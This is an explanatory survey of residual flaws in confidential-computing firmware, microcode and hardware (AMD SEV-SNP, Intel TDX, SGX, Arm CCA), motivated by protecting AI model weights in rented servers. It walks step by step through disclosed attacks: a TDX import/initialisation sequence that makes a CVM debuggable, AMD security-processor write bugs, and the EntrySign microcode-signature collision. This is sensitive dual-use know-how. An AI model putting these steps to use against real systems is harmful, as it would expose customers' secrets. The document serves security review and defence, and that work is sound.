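# Residual vulnerabilities in the firmware, microcode and hardware of trusted execution environments

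## What does a trusted execution environment protect, and what must its user trust?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that shields code and data from the machine's operator and from other software. It protects data while a processor is working on it, which disk and network encryption do not. Cloud companies sell TEEs mainly as confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which are whole virtual machines run as TEEs. AMD's current design is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), which its server processors have supported since 2021. Intel's counterpart is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

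The isolation depends on the processor, its vendor-signed firmware, and its microcode. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions inside the processor that implement complex operations; the vendor supplies it, and a patch can replace it. Researchers have found serious flaws in all three, and such a flaw can give the operator the access that the TEE is meant to prevent.

### Whom the customer trusts

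A company that rents a server to run a language model it has trained will have the model's weights, users' prompts and various keys in the server's memory. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can read and write all of that memory, and the registers too. The company therefore trusts the hypervisor, the host operating system, the motherboard firmware (BIOS or UEFI), the provider's management software, and every employee with administrator access to any of them. It also trusts the processor and its microcode. Providers respond with background checks and access audits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these controls are administrative. The hypervisor can still read and write the memory and registers.

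The user of a CVM no longer has to trust most of the items on that list. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats only three things as fully trusted: the processor chip, the virtual machine itself, and the security processor. The security processor, also called the PSP or ASP, is a separate processor on the chip that sets up CVMs and signs reports about them. AMD assumes that everything else is malicious and possibly conspiring, including the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, plug-in devices and other customers' virtual machines. The components that must still be trusted are usually called the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the promised protection. The host is the operator's side of the machine, including the hypervisor and motherboard firmware.

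The TCB includes the customer's own software and, in one respect, the cloud provider, as well as the hardware manufacturer. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, therefore goes a little too far in describing the manufacturer as the only point of trust left. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's security depends on whoever houses the running machine not carrying out invasive physical attacks on it. The host is usually the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as untrusted, so a customer who doubts the provider's system administrators must still trust the people with physical access to the machine.

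Using a CVM removes the hypervisor, the host operating system and a large staff from the TCB, but adds the firmware that manages CVMs, which has no role in an ordinary virtual machine.

### From launch to the release of a key

The steps are easiest to follow on one machine, here an SEV-SNP one.

Before launch, the customer prepares an initial image, which typically contains virtual firmware, a Linux kernel, a small starting file system and the kernel's command line. The image starts out unencrypted, so it should hold no secrets. The weights are on an encrypted disk, and the customer keeps the key. The customer also computes the image's expected hash.

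The host then asks the security processor to create the CVM. The security processor draws a random encryption key for this one machine and loads it into the memory controller, where software on the main cores can't read it. The host hands over the image one page at a time (a page is usually 4 KB), and the security processor folds each page into a running hash called the launch digest. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

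new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The sign ‖ means joining the data end to end, and the metadata include the page's address and type. Each value depends on the one before, so altering a single byte, loading a page at a different address or loading pages out of order changes the final digest. The host can still load an altered image, but the digest won't match the expected one.

Once the CVM is running, its data are unencrypted only inside the processor chip, in registers and caches. An engine in the memory controller encrypts the data on their way to the memory chips. Each memory request carries a tag identifying the CVM it came from, and the controller uses that tag to pick the key. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so the same data look different when stored in two places, and the host gains nothing useful by copying encrypted blocks from one place to another.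 When the CVM pauses and the host takes over, the processor also encrypts the CVM's registers.

With encryption alone, the host can still choose which physical page backs each address the CVM uses. Even without the key, it could restore an old copy of a page (replay), overwrite a page with junk (corruption), map two addresses to the same physical page (aliasing), or change the page behind a single address (remapping).

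AMD addresses this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), an in-memory table that records each memory page's owner and permitted access. It has one 16-byte entry per 4 KB page, so a server with 1 TiB of memory needs an RMP of about 4 GiB. After translating an address, the processor looks up the entry for the resulting physical page. A CVM's access to its private memory succeeds only if the entry lists that CVM as the owner, matches the guest address it used, and shows that it has accepted the page. A host write to the page fails because the host doesn't own it. Host reads skip the check, on the reasoning that they return only encrypted data.

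Acceptance is meant to stop the host from remapping the CVM's memory. The host assigns a page with one instruction, and the hardware marks the new entry as not yet accepted. Only the CVM can run the second instruction, which accepts it. Suppose the CVM has stored a secret at address A, on physical page X, and the host redirects A to page Y. The host can create an entry for Y with the right owner and address, but the entry is still unaccepted, so the CVM's next access raises an exception. Because the CVM's kernel had already accepted A, the exception shows that the host has tampered with the mapping, and the kernel can shut down. This only works if the kernel never accepts the same address twice, which is one reason the customer's own image belongs in the TCB.

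As a result, AMD says, a CVM that can read a private page must read the value it last wrote there. This guarantee is called freshness. SEV-SNP enforces freshness through rules about who may write to memory. If an old copy of the data reached the memory chips by bypassing those rules, it would decrypt normally.

So far, a remote customer has no evidence that any of this happened. Attestation provides that evidence in a signed report that identifies which code and firmware versions the TEE is running. The exchange works as follows.

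1. The CVM generates a key pair. It asks the security processor for a report and includes a hash that covers its public key and a random number from the customer. The host carries the request but can't read or alter it, because the security processor gave the CVM communication keys at launch.
2. The security processor returns a report with the launch digest, the CVM's policy settings, the firmware and microcode versions, and the hash from the request. It signs with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from those same version numbers.
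3. The customer's software follows the certificates back to AMD's root key and checks the signature. It compares the digest with the expected one, confirms that debugging is off and that the versions are recent enough, and checks that the hash matches the CVM's public key and the random number.
4. If everything fits, the customer sends the disk key over a channel that only the holder of the CVM's private key can open. The CVM unlocks the disk, loads the weights and starts answering prompts.

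A valid signature by itself proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. Most of the security depends on the comparisons that follow the signature check. The customer cannot take back the key after sending it, so a hostile host can either forge the report and receive the key directly, or let an honest launch go ahead and break the isolation afterwards.

### The layers that remain trusted

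The lowest layer is the silicon and its fuses. The vendor designs the chip, and the customer has no practical way to compare the finished product with the design. Silicon has no signature to check, so the customer must rely on the fused secret and on the vendor's word that no backdoor was added during manufacturing and that the root keys are safe.

The next component the user must trust is the boot code in read-only memory. The chip's designer writes this code, and it starts the chain of checks on later firmware. Nobody can replace it after manufacture, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip unless a later stage can work around it. On AMD servers, the security processor boots first. It prepares the memory and then starts one of the main cores, which runs the motherboard's untrusted UEFI.

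The vendor also writes and signs the microcode, and outsiders see very little of it. When Google (2023) reviewed TDX, Intel opened the source of the components under review but not low-level code such as microcode, and the reviewers conceded that parts of their assessment were "based on trust." A second joint review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), describes MCHECK, a routine that runs as part of a microcode patch and verifies that the BIOS has configured the platform correctly. Every CVM on the machine depends on MCHECK for protection against a hostile BIOS. The reviewers call it "undocumented, closed source, and complex," and they left it out of the review because its source code was not available.

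The two vendors' designs differ above the microcode. On AMD, the security processor's firmware manages CVMs. Powell divides this firmware into a boot loader, an operating system and the SEV-SNP firmware itself. AMD writes and signs all three, but they ship in the same image as the motherboard maker's UEFI, which AMD does not sign. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *FABRICKED* lists the whole SEV-SNP TCB as the hardware, microcode, security-processor firmware and CVM image.

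Intel uses the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the main processor and manages Intel's CVMs. A signed loader verifies a second loader, which verifies and installs the module. This layer is the easiest for outsiders to read because the module is not encrypted and its source is public. By Swidowski and colleagues' count, version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, largely to let a running CVM move between machines and contain further virtual machines. About 8,000 of those lines are definitions and tables.

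AMD is more open than Intel about some parts of its chips. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how each company checks the settings of the interconnect inside the chip, but they gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD, where they had documentation, an open-source reference implementation and binaries they could disassemble.

The last layer is the customer's own image. The customer writes or chooses it, can read all of its code if the software is open source, and can sign the expected digest beforehand so that the security processor won't finish launching any other image. Attestation identifies the image but doesn't assess its quality, so an image with a backdoor still produces a valid report. The launch digest also doesn't cover programs that the CVM loads after it boots. If the model runs on a GPU, the customer must also trust the GPU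 and its firmware.

### Four designs and their threat models

Intel's older SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects an enclave, a part of one program, and excludes even the surrounding operating system from the TCB. SGX remains important because TDX depends on it for attestation. According to Intel's September 2025 specification of the TDX Module, the module first produces a report that only the same machine can verify. An SGX program called the quoting enclave then checks that report and signs a version that remote parties can verify. An SGX failure that exposed the quoting enclave's signing key would therefore undermine TDX attestation even if the TDX Module had no flaws.

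Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides the processor into four "worlds" (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024). Protected virtual machines, called realms, run in one of them under firmware called the RMM, and a monitor in the Root world handles every switch between worlds. Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support* covers the underlying boot ROM, boot firmware and runtime firmware at the highest privilege level. Bertani and colleagues compared the vendors' stated protections against replay, corruption, aliasing and remapping, and marked all four as implementation-dependent for Arm CCA, which means they depend on who builds the chip.

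| Design | What it isolates | What keeps the host out of protected pages | Trusted vendor code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Processor checks against the RMP, plus encryption | Microcode; the security processor's boot loader, operating system and SEV-SNP firmware |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The TDX Module's page tracking and protected page tables, plus encryption | Microcode, including MCHECK; two loaders; the TDX Module; the SGX quoting enclave |
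| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Processor checks on enclave memory | Microcode; the quoting enclave |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine (realm) | Separation of worlds, under the monitor and the RMM | Boot ROM and boot firmware; the monitor; the RMM |

Intel and AMD both treat the host as potentially hostile. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the BIOS, the hypervisor, the host operating system, attached devices and the platform's administrator as untrusted. AMD adopted this position only with SEV-SNP. It had designed the two previous generations for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable," meaning that it might contain bugs but would not deliberately attack its guests.

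Neither company promises availability. The host can deny a CVM processor time or switch it off, and no memory protection could prevent that. AMD even guarantees that the host can always regain control of the machine from a CVM.

Customers are mostly responsible for defending against side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, cache use or memory access patterns. AMD offers optional protection against some of them and otherwise advises careful programming, especially in cryptographic code. It also does not try to prevent "fingerprinting", working out what program a CVM is running from its behaviour, arguing that customers care more about protecting their data than about hiding which database version they use.

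The wording differs most on physical attacks. AMD covers the cold-boot attack, in which someone removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but excludes attacks on the memory bus while the CVM runs. Intel says TDX helps against several active attacks on the memory interface, including modifying, relocating and aliasing memory contents, but excludes physical replay. When researchers reported a memory-aliasing attack that needed physical access to the motherboard, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation, because the attack fell outside its published threat model.

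The industry's own goal is also modest. Bertani and colleagues report that the Confidential Computing Consortium, the trade body for this technology, aims to make attacks on a running platform economically or logically not worth attempting, rather than impossible.

### Why a harmless bug becomes a breach

An ordinary virtual machine runs on the same hardware as a CVM, and a catastrophic flaw in the silicon or microcode would hurt both, but different attackers might exploit it. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes this change for the Linux kernel. Kernel developers traditionally trusted the hardware, firmware and boot loader, and worried about malicious programs and network attackers. Confidential computing adds the host as an attacker, one that sits on the same physical machine and controls most of the kernel's communication with the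 hardware. The host can feed the kernel malformed data, or well-formed data with a harmful value, such as a false time or predictable "random" numbers.

AMD gives the example of a hypervisor that misreports how much memory a guest needs for saving certain registers. Operating systems query the processor for this size, and hypervisors routinely intercept the query and supply the result themselves. If the figure is too small, the guest reserves too little space, and the processor later writes past the end of it. In an ordinary virtual machine this is a low-priority bug, because the hypervisor can already read the guest's data. In a CVM the same error may let the hypervisor attack the guest, so SEV-SNP includes an optional check of these results by the security processor.

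The same reasoning applies to the trusted layers themselves, and the host supplies many of their inputs. It sends commands to the security processor or the TDX Module and provides the memory in which they keep their records. On Intel machines, the BIOS proposes which memory ranges may hold protected pages, and MCHECK has to catch a bad proposal. According to Schlüter and colleagues, AMD lets the motherboard's firmware program some of the chip's internal routing almost freely and relies on the security processor to check the result before it enables SEV-SNP.

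When the host was trusted, a missed case in one of these checks gave an attacker nothing, because anyone able to supply the bad value already controlled the host and could read every virtual machine on it. In a TEE, only that check keeps the same party out of the customer's memory. This applies to flaws that take host privileges to trigger; a microcode bug that any customer's program could trigger was always dangerous. Flaws that need host privileges mattered little for security before TEEs, so there was less reason to look for them, and some of the affected code predates the idea of a hostile host.

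Vendors handle known flaws with security version numbers. Each trusted component has one, and the vendor raises it after a security fix so that attestation can distinguish patched from unpatched firmware. Intel counts a trusted computing base (TCB) as up to date when every component's number meets a threshold published by that component's author. TCB recovery means patching a trusted component and making attestation show which machines lack the patch.

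Checking version numbers can't reveal a residual vulnerability, a flaw that remains in a trusted component after review and release, whether unknown to everyone or known only to a few. The TDX Module had one even though Google and Intel had examined version 1.0 and Microsoft and Intel had examined version 1.5. In 2025, Swidowski and colleagues examined version 1.5 again and found a vulnerability in the latest production release that let the host fully compromise a CVM. Before Intel fixed it, a fully updated machine with that flaw would have passed every check on its version numbers. Google saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

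## What have reviews of the firmware found?

AMD and Intel have given engineers from cloud companies access to their TEE firmware in at least four joint reviews. Each review found a way for a hostile host to break into a CVM, and the vendors then fixed those flaws. The figures in the table come from Forshaw (2022) for the AMD review, Google Project Zero (2023) for TDX 1.0, Intel's technical report for the Microsoft review, and Swidowski and colleagues for the latest review.

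| Review | What the reviewers had | What they examined | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and AMD, 2022 | Firmware source code and production chips | The security processor's firmware on third-generation EPYC servers | 19 issues |
| Google and Intel, 2023 | Source code and design documents, but no TDX hardware | TDX Module 1.0 and its two loaders, before release | 10 vulnerabilities and 5 hardening changes |
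| Microsoft and Intel, 2023–24 | Joint work with Intel's engineers, including a two-week hackathon | TDX 1.5 | 6 vulnerabilities |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | Source code, documentation and a TDX server | TDX Module 1.5, mainly live migration and partitioning | 5 vulnerabilities and 11 lesser items |

### AMD's security processor

In *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (2022), Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor, can send the security processor any command with any data, and can plug a malicious device into the server. They read the source code by hand and wrote fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of odd inputs. They also ran Wycheproof, a collection of tests for known cryptographic mistakes, and used a programmable expansion card to imitate the malicious device.

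One of the bugs came from the interaction of three behaviors, each reasonable on its own. The processor marks a certain hypervisor page as unchangeable while the page is in use. The firmware's routine for classifying pages had no case for such a page, so it returned the default, "not covered by the RMP". Another routine, which copies data out of a CVM, skips its size check for pages outside the RMP, because the RMP holds no size for them. The host could therefore get the firmware to copy 2 MB of data onto a 4 KB page and overwrite the protected pages next to it.

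A single stray write like this can defeat SEV-SNP completely. The RMP's own entries mark the table's pages as off limits to the host. Once the host has overwritten those entries, it can edit the table directly and take over any page.

The expansion card also revealed that the firmware accepted addresses that led to a plugged-in device instead of memory. A host could put a CVM's control page on the card and return different contents each time the firmware read it, including contents that turned on debugging. AMD changed the firmware to check that the machine's address map is locked and that each address leads to memory.

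The reviewers also re-examined a flaw that Google had reported in 2019, which let an attacker extract the private key that identifies an AMD machine by sending malformed input to the key exchange. AMD's fix was incomplete, although the reviewers couldn't exploit the remaining gap. They did find another way to get the key. The firmware saves its identity keys outside the chip in encrypted form, and it had masked every saved version with the same stream of bits. An attacker could run the old firmware, extract the old key, and compare it with the saved copy to recover the mask. After installing the patched firmware, the attacker could use the mask to read the new key. The fix was to use a fresh random starting value for every save.

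Some of Cohen and colleagues' attacks failed. They suspected that an instruction for discarding cached data might let the host undo changes to the RMP, but the changes survived when they ran it on a real chip. They also found a memory overwrite in the most privileged part of the firmware that might have weakened its cryptography, but exploiting it required two commands to run at once, and the firmware handles one at a time. They concluded that the firmware met "a high security bar". The review did not cover physical attacks or the host's ability to read encrypted memory repeatedly and watch for changes.

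### TDX before and after its release

Aktas, Cohen and colleagues spent nine months reviewing Intel's unreleased code for TDX 1.0 (*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, 2023). They listed 81 potential lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues. Intel fixed the issues before launch, so none received a public CVE number, the industry's identifier for known vulnerabilities.

The worst vulnerability, explained in *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023), was in the first of the two loaders. The loader runs with high privileges and interrupts switched off. When exiting, it switched interrupts back on a few instructions before giving up those privileges, and it used a table of interrupt handlers whose address the host had supplied. The host could also supply a bad value that made one of those last instructions fail. The processor then jumped to code of the host's choosing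 while it still had the loader's privileges, which include write access to the memory that holds the TDX Module. The reviewers hid that code in a part of the loader file that Intel's signature didn't cover. They had no TDX machine, so they demonstrated the attack on Intel's simulator.

Another issue involved Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. In one mode, TDX uses a single bit to mark a piece of memory as private. Error correction makes it much harder to flip that bit unnoticed, but no component checked that error correction was on, so a hostile BIOS could have turned it off.

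Microsoft's review covered TDX 1.5, the version that introduced live migration. Hania and Netzer's *Compromising confidential VMs and then fixing it* describes a complete takeover of a confidential VM (CVM). The host exports the victim CVM, obtains the session keys that protect the exported data, reads or changes any of that data, and imports the altered copy. Customers could not tell a fresh CVM from one the host had taken over this way, and the host could steal secrets from existing CVMs as long as they allowed migration. In TDX 1.5.05, Intel disabled the feature the attack relied on and added information about the destination to the attestation report.

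### Why live migration made the TDX Module larger

Cloud providers move running virtual machines between servers to repair hardware or install updates. The two hypervisors can copy an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but they must not be able to read a CVM's memory. The TDX Module on the source machine therefore encrypts the CVM's memory and state into bundles, which the untrusted host carries to the module on the destination machine. A helper CVM on each side checks the two platforms against a migration policy and passes on the session key. The modules must also ensure that pages arrive in the right order and that only one copy of the CVM runs at a time.

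Most of the 34,862 added lines are for migration and partitioning, which nests virtual machines inside a CVM. Customers who use neither feature still depend on this code. Swidowski and colleagues found that Intel sometimes adds a feature to the module before the other components it needs are ready, so attackers can reach code that no customer can use yet. They left the migration helper out of their review because it wasn't ready.

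The 2025 team had a server that could run TDX, which the 2023 team had lacked. They built a toolkit for it that let them call the TDX module's functions directly from short Python scripts, put CVMs into unusual states and test attacks on the production release. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* adds that an internal security team gave technical guidance and passed each finding to the engineers responsible.

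### How a protected machine became debuggable

The most serious finding was CVE-2025-30513, with a severity score of 7.9 out of 10. Every CVM under TDX has a set of attributes, which appear in its attestation report. One attribute makes the CVM debuggable, which gives the host access to all its private memory, and another makes it migratable. A CVM must not be both.

The host can set up a CVM by initialising a new one from parameters it supplies or by importing one from another machine. The module allows either operation only on a blank CVM in the "uninitialised" state.

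An import starts with 12 KB of encrypted description in three parts. The second part contains the attributes. Before writing them, the module verifies that the CVM is migratable and not debuggable. Because the whole process takes a while, the module checks for pending interrupts after each part. If it finds any, it saves its progress and returns control to the host, which can resume the import later. The CVM remains "uninitialised" until all three parts have been imported.

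Initialisation has a different check, which lets the host request a debuggable CVM as long as it is not also migratable. The module writes the attributes before it checks the remaining parameters. If one of those is invalid, the call returns an error and the CVM remains "uninitialised", but the module doesn't restore the old attributes.

A hostile host on the receiving machine can combine the two:

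1. It starts to import a customer's CVM and floods the processor with interrupts, so that the import pauses after the second part.
2. It asks the module to initialise the same CVM as debuggable, and deliberately includes an invalid parameter further on. The call fails, but only after it has replaced the attributes.
3. It resumes the import. The module has already checked the attributes and doesn't look at them again, so the import finishes normally and the customer's CVM is now debuggable.

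The host can then read the key that decrypts the migration data and use it to decrypt everything the source machine sends. This is possible even if the customer attested the CVM on an honest source machine, found it non-debuggable, and handed over its secrets before the migration began.

The failed call also sets the number of virtual processors to zero, so the host can't import the customer's processors into that copy. But the host can build another CVM from the decrypted data, or cancel the migration and use stolen credentials against the original. The host doesn't need a second server, because it can start a migration from a machine to itself, never finish it, and keep exporting memory to watch the CVM as it runs.

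Each check works on its own. The import call never accepts a debuggable CVM, and the initialisation call never produces one that is both debuggable and migratable. A lock prevents the two calls from running at once, and the state check prevents either from running on a CVM that is already set up. But the "uninitialised" state covered both a blank CVM and one that was partway through an import. The module recorded the paused import in a separate structure, which the initialisation code did not check.

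Intel fixed this by adding a new state, START_IMPORT, so that the module no longer lets the host initialise a CVM once its import has begun. Restoring the attributes after a failed call, or adding a second check at the end of the import, would also have stopped this particular sequence, but the host could still have initialised a CVM during an import.

Only migratable CVMs were vulnerable. Google had never enabled live migration in production, and its customers can confirm this from their attestation reports. Swidowski and colleagues advised customers of other cloud providers to check that migration was disabled on their CVMs until the fix was in place.

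### The other four vulnerabilities

CVE-2025-32007, scored 4.4, is an arithmetic mistake in the code that reads migration data. The module counts down the bytes left to read, but specially crafted data could make it subtract more than was left. Because the counter can't hold negative numbers, it wrapped round to a value near four billion, and the module kept reading past the end of the data. Other limits kept the overrun to 8 KB of the module's own working memory. An attack requires a hostile host and a hostile migration helper working together. It reveals information that weakens two defences against further attacks: the random placement of code in memory and a secret value used to detect overwritten data.

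The remaining three, each scored 4.1, involve speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. An attacker can train the processor to predict wrongly, make it read memory beyond a limit, and infer the contents from those traces. Code that allows this is called a Spectre gadget.

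CVE-2025-27572 let a hostile CVM leak the module's memory one bit at a time through the code that handles certain special registers. The other two flaws required a hostile host. In CVE-2025-32467, the module could speculatively use a pointer it had never set, and the attacker could influence the pointer's leftover value. In CVE-2025-27940, the module checked a slot number correctly, but too late to stop the processor from speculatively using it. Intel's fixes were small. It set the pointers in CVE-2025-32467 and made the processor wait for the result of the check in the other two cases. Such leaks matter because the module maps customers' private memory and keys into its own address space while it works on them.

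Intel did not class the 11 lesser items as vulnerabilities. Several could only crash or block TDX, and Intel does not promise that TDX will stay available. One existed only in debugging versions of the module. It was not always obvious which bugs should count as vulnerabilities, though. Another arithmetic bug in the same migration code leaked much the same information as CVE-2025-32007, but Intel gave it no CVE, reasoning that the leak was confined to a small area and that the defences it weakened were only secondary.

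### What Gemini and static analysis contributed

Swidowski and colleagues found all three speculative flaws with the help of Gemini, Google's language model. They reviewed 97 entry points to the module, which are the calls that the host and CVMs can make and the routines that run when a CVM hands over control. For each one, they gave Gemini the relevant source code, the matching part of the specification and a description of what makes a gadget exploitable. A faster version of Gemini then summarised the answers.

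The run took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, which took about three days to sort by hand. Almost half were duplicates. Others concerned memory that the attacker could read anyway, or loops that would be very hard to exploit. Of the sixteen gadgets left, Intel had already fixed nine, and two were unexploitable because the processor stops speculating when control leaves the module. The other five were new, and Intel grouped them by cause into the three CVEs.

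Gemini was less efficient at finding memory corruption and logic errors. Its reports looked plausible, and when they were wrong, the mistakes often resembled those of a human reviewer, so checking them was slow. The model tended not to retract a bug once it had reported it, so the team had a separate session review each report. The source code was slightly longer than the one million tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in at once, so the team had to feed it in pieces. Working through the module one call at a time suits Spectre gadgets, which usually sit inside a single call, but it is poorly suited to a flaw like CVE-2025-30513, where two calls are each acceptable and only their order is dangerous. Newer models that can take in the whole module might do better.

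Conventional static analysis, in which a program examines source code without running it, found little. The tool Frama-C flagged several possible memory errors, but all were false alarms. Compiling the code for Frama-C did show that the module set its pointers inconsistently, the weakness behind CVE-2025-32467. Comparing versions 1.0 and 1.5 was more useful. It showed that Intel had corrected a small helper function that changed a register without declaring the change to the compiler. The reviewers then found the same mistake in several other helpers, though none was exploitable in the code as Intel had compiled it.

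The team also reported attacks that didn't work. For example, they considered whether a host could export the same page twice under identical encryption and compare the results to see whether its contents had changed. A counter prevents this. The counter could in theory wrap round to an old value, but they estimated that forcing it to do so would take about 2,285 years.

### What an outsider found in AMD's published code

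AMD published part of its SEV firmware source code in August 2023. IT-Online reported that AMD presented the release as a chance for customers to review the technology thoroughly. In 2024, Dohrmann's *All Your Secrets Belong to Us* presented three vulnerabilities in the firmware, with working attacks.

The security processor can write to any memory, and the hardware doesn't apply the RMP checks to it, so its firmware has to look up a page's owner before writing a command's response there. The firmware skipped this step for one attestation command (CVE-2024-21980). A host could use the command to write a fixed value into memory it was not supposed to modify, including the control page that holds the seed for a CVM's encryption key.

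Dohrmann overwrote a victim CVM's seed this way, recorded its encrypted memory while it ran, and shut it down. He then started his own CVM in the same place, with debugging allowed, and overwrote its seed the same way. This gave his CVM the same key as the victim's, so he could use the debugging commands to decrypt the recording.

CVE-2024-21978 involved the ordinary memory in which AMD lets the firmware store certificates. The firmware checked that it owned this memory during setup but not afterwards, so the host could take the memory back, turn it into another CVM's control page, and have the firmware write random data over it. Occasionally the random data would both allow debugging and point to another CVM's key. Dohrmann put the odds at about 1 in 20 million per attempt, or about one success a day at 300 attempts a second. The host can prepare the attack before the victim starts. Exploiting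 the third flaw, CVE-2023-31355, took only small changes to the first attack.

None of these attacks depends on what the victim is running. They resemble a flaw that Google's 2022 review had already found, in which the firmware wrote to pages that the host could reassign midway. AMD reworked many of the firmware's commands to verify ownership before writing. It is unclear whether the unchecked attestation command predates that work or was added later. A researcher with part of the source found the unchecked command after a team with much fuller access had dealt with the same type of mistake.

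### How far a review can be trusted

A joint review gives good evidence about the flaws it finds and the attacks it tries, but much weaker evidence that there are no other flaws. Google found a flaw in live migration that allowed the takeover of a CVM, although Microsoft and Intel had already found and fixed another such flaw in the same feature. Cohen and Eads had warned in 2023 that the technology's complexity and newness would probably bring "a long tail of issues."

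The number of findings is a poor measure of how safe one product is compared with another. Google examined TDX 1.0 before release and TDX 1.5 after release, with different tools and in different components, and Intel decided which of the later findings counted as vulnerabilities. The published reports on the AMD review and on TDX 1.0 also describe only some of the issues in detail.

The vendor also helps decide what reviewers see and when the public learns what they found. Intel shipped fixes for the five flaws between September and December 2025 but set public disclosure for February 2026, and Google agreed. There were practical reasons for the delay, since cloud providers need months to test a new TDX Module and customers need time to update their attestation rules before TCB recovery begins. Until disclosure, though, customers did not know about a flaw that could expose a migratable CVM.

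The largest gap in the reviews is the code and attacks they did not cover. Google's 2026 review excluded the SGX quoting enclave, the Linux code on either side of the TDX Module, and side channels that reveal which parts of memory a CVM is using. In both of its TDX reviews, Google lacked access to the source code of MCHECK, which verifies the BIOS's configuration. Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise the whole chain that starts TDX, including the loaders and the module whose code they had reviewed.

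## What happens when the processor's microcode or core is flawed?

Outside researchers have had no source code for the microcode or the core's circuits, so they have found most of the flaws described here by experimenting on finished chips. A flaw at this level can expose a CVM even if the firmware that manages it has no bugs.

### How a microcode patch reaches the processor

Microcode carries out a complex instruction as a series of smaller steps, sometimes more than fifty. The original microcode is stored in read-only memory on the chip. Manufacturers later added a small writable memory, especially after a division bug in Intel's Pentium came to light in 1994. A patch in the writable memory overrides parts of the original microcode.

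The BIOS loads a patch when the machine starts, and the operating system can replace it with a newer one. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) shows both steps in the start-up log of an AMD server. The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the processor starts from the factory version the next time.

On a cloud server, the host controls both the BIOS and the operating system, so it delivers code that runs underneath the CVM. Only the vendor's signature on each patch prevents the host from delivering its own code.

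In a talk also titled *EntrySign*, Google's researchers placed microcode below both the operating system and system management mode, a protected mode that motherboard firmware uses. Microcode has "maximum control over the x86 core" and its internal buffers. A malicious patch could change what an instruction does, including when a CVM runs it. Memory encryption would not prevent this, because the core works on decrypted data.

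AMD's server and desktop processors since 2017 have used cores from a family named Zen. The servers that support SEV-SNP have Zen 3, Zen 4 or Zen 5 cores. A patch for these chips comes with AMD's public key and a signature, and the processor checks it in two steps:

1. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the public key and compares it with the hash of AMD's real key. This shows whether the key is AMD's.
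2. It computes a hash of the patch's contents and uses the public key to verify that AMD signed that hash.

The signature covers only the patch's hash, so it is also valid for any other patch with the same hash. The hash function must therefore be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

### EntrySign: the wrong function for the job

In 2024, five Google researchers found that AMD's processors did not use a collision-resistant hash. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation that AMD had used AES-CMAC in both steps. AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. An outsider without the key can't compute the right code for an altered message, but the code isn't guaranteed to reveal changes made by someone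 who has the key.

The arithmetic shows why. AES-CMAC cuts a message into 16-byte blocks M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and works through them in order. Starting from C₀ = 0, it computes

Cᵢ = E(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

where E is AES encryption under the secret key and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. (The last block also includes a value derived from the key.) The final C is the code.

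Suppose an attacker knows the key and wants to change the start of a message without changing its code. The attacker writes new opening blocks and computes the new intermediate value, C′ᵢ₋₁, which will differ from the original Cᵢ₋₁. The next block can cancel the difference:

M′ᵢ = Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ C′ᵢ₋₁

When the function combines C′ᵢ₋₁ with M′ᵢ, the two copies of C′ᵢ₋₁ cancel out and leave Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ, as in the original. From there on the two computations are identical, so they produce the same final code. The attacker needs only 16 bytes in the message whose value doesn't otherwise matter. Without the key, the attacker could not compute the intermediate values needed to find the correction. A proper hash function has no key, and knowing its intermediate values gives no practical way to find such a correction.

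The researchers extracted AMD's key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as the example key in the US standards agency's publication on CMAC. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. Even a random key would only have delayed the problem, because every Zen processor uses the key to check patches. An attacker who extracts it from one chip, for example by examining the read-only memory under an electron microscope, can attack all the others that use it. The researchers thought it safe to assume that no such key would stay secret forever.

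They used the key to break both steps of the check. They made new public keys with the same hash as AMD's and a patch with the same hash as something AMD had signed.

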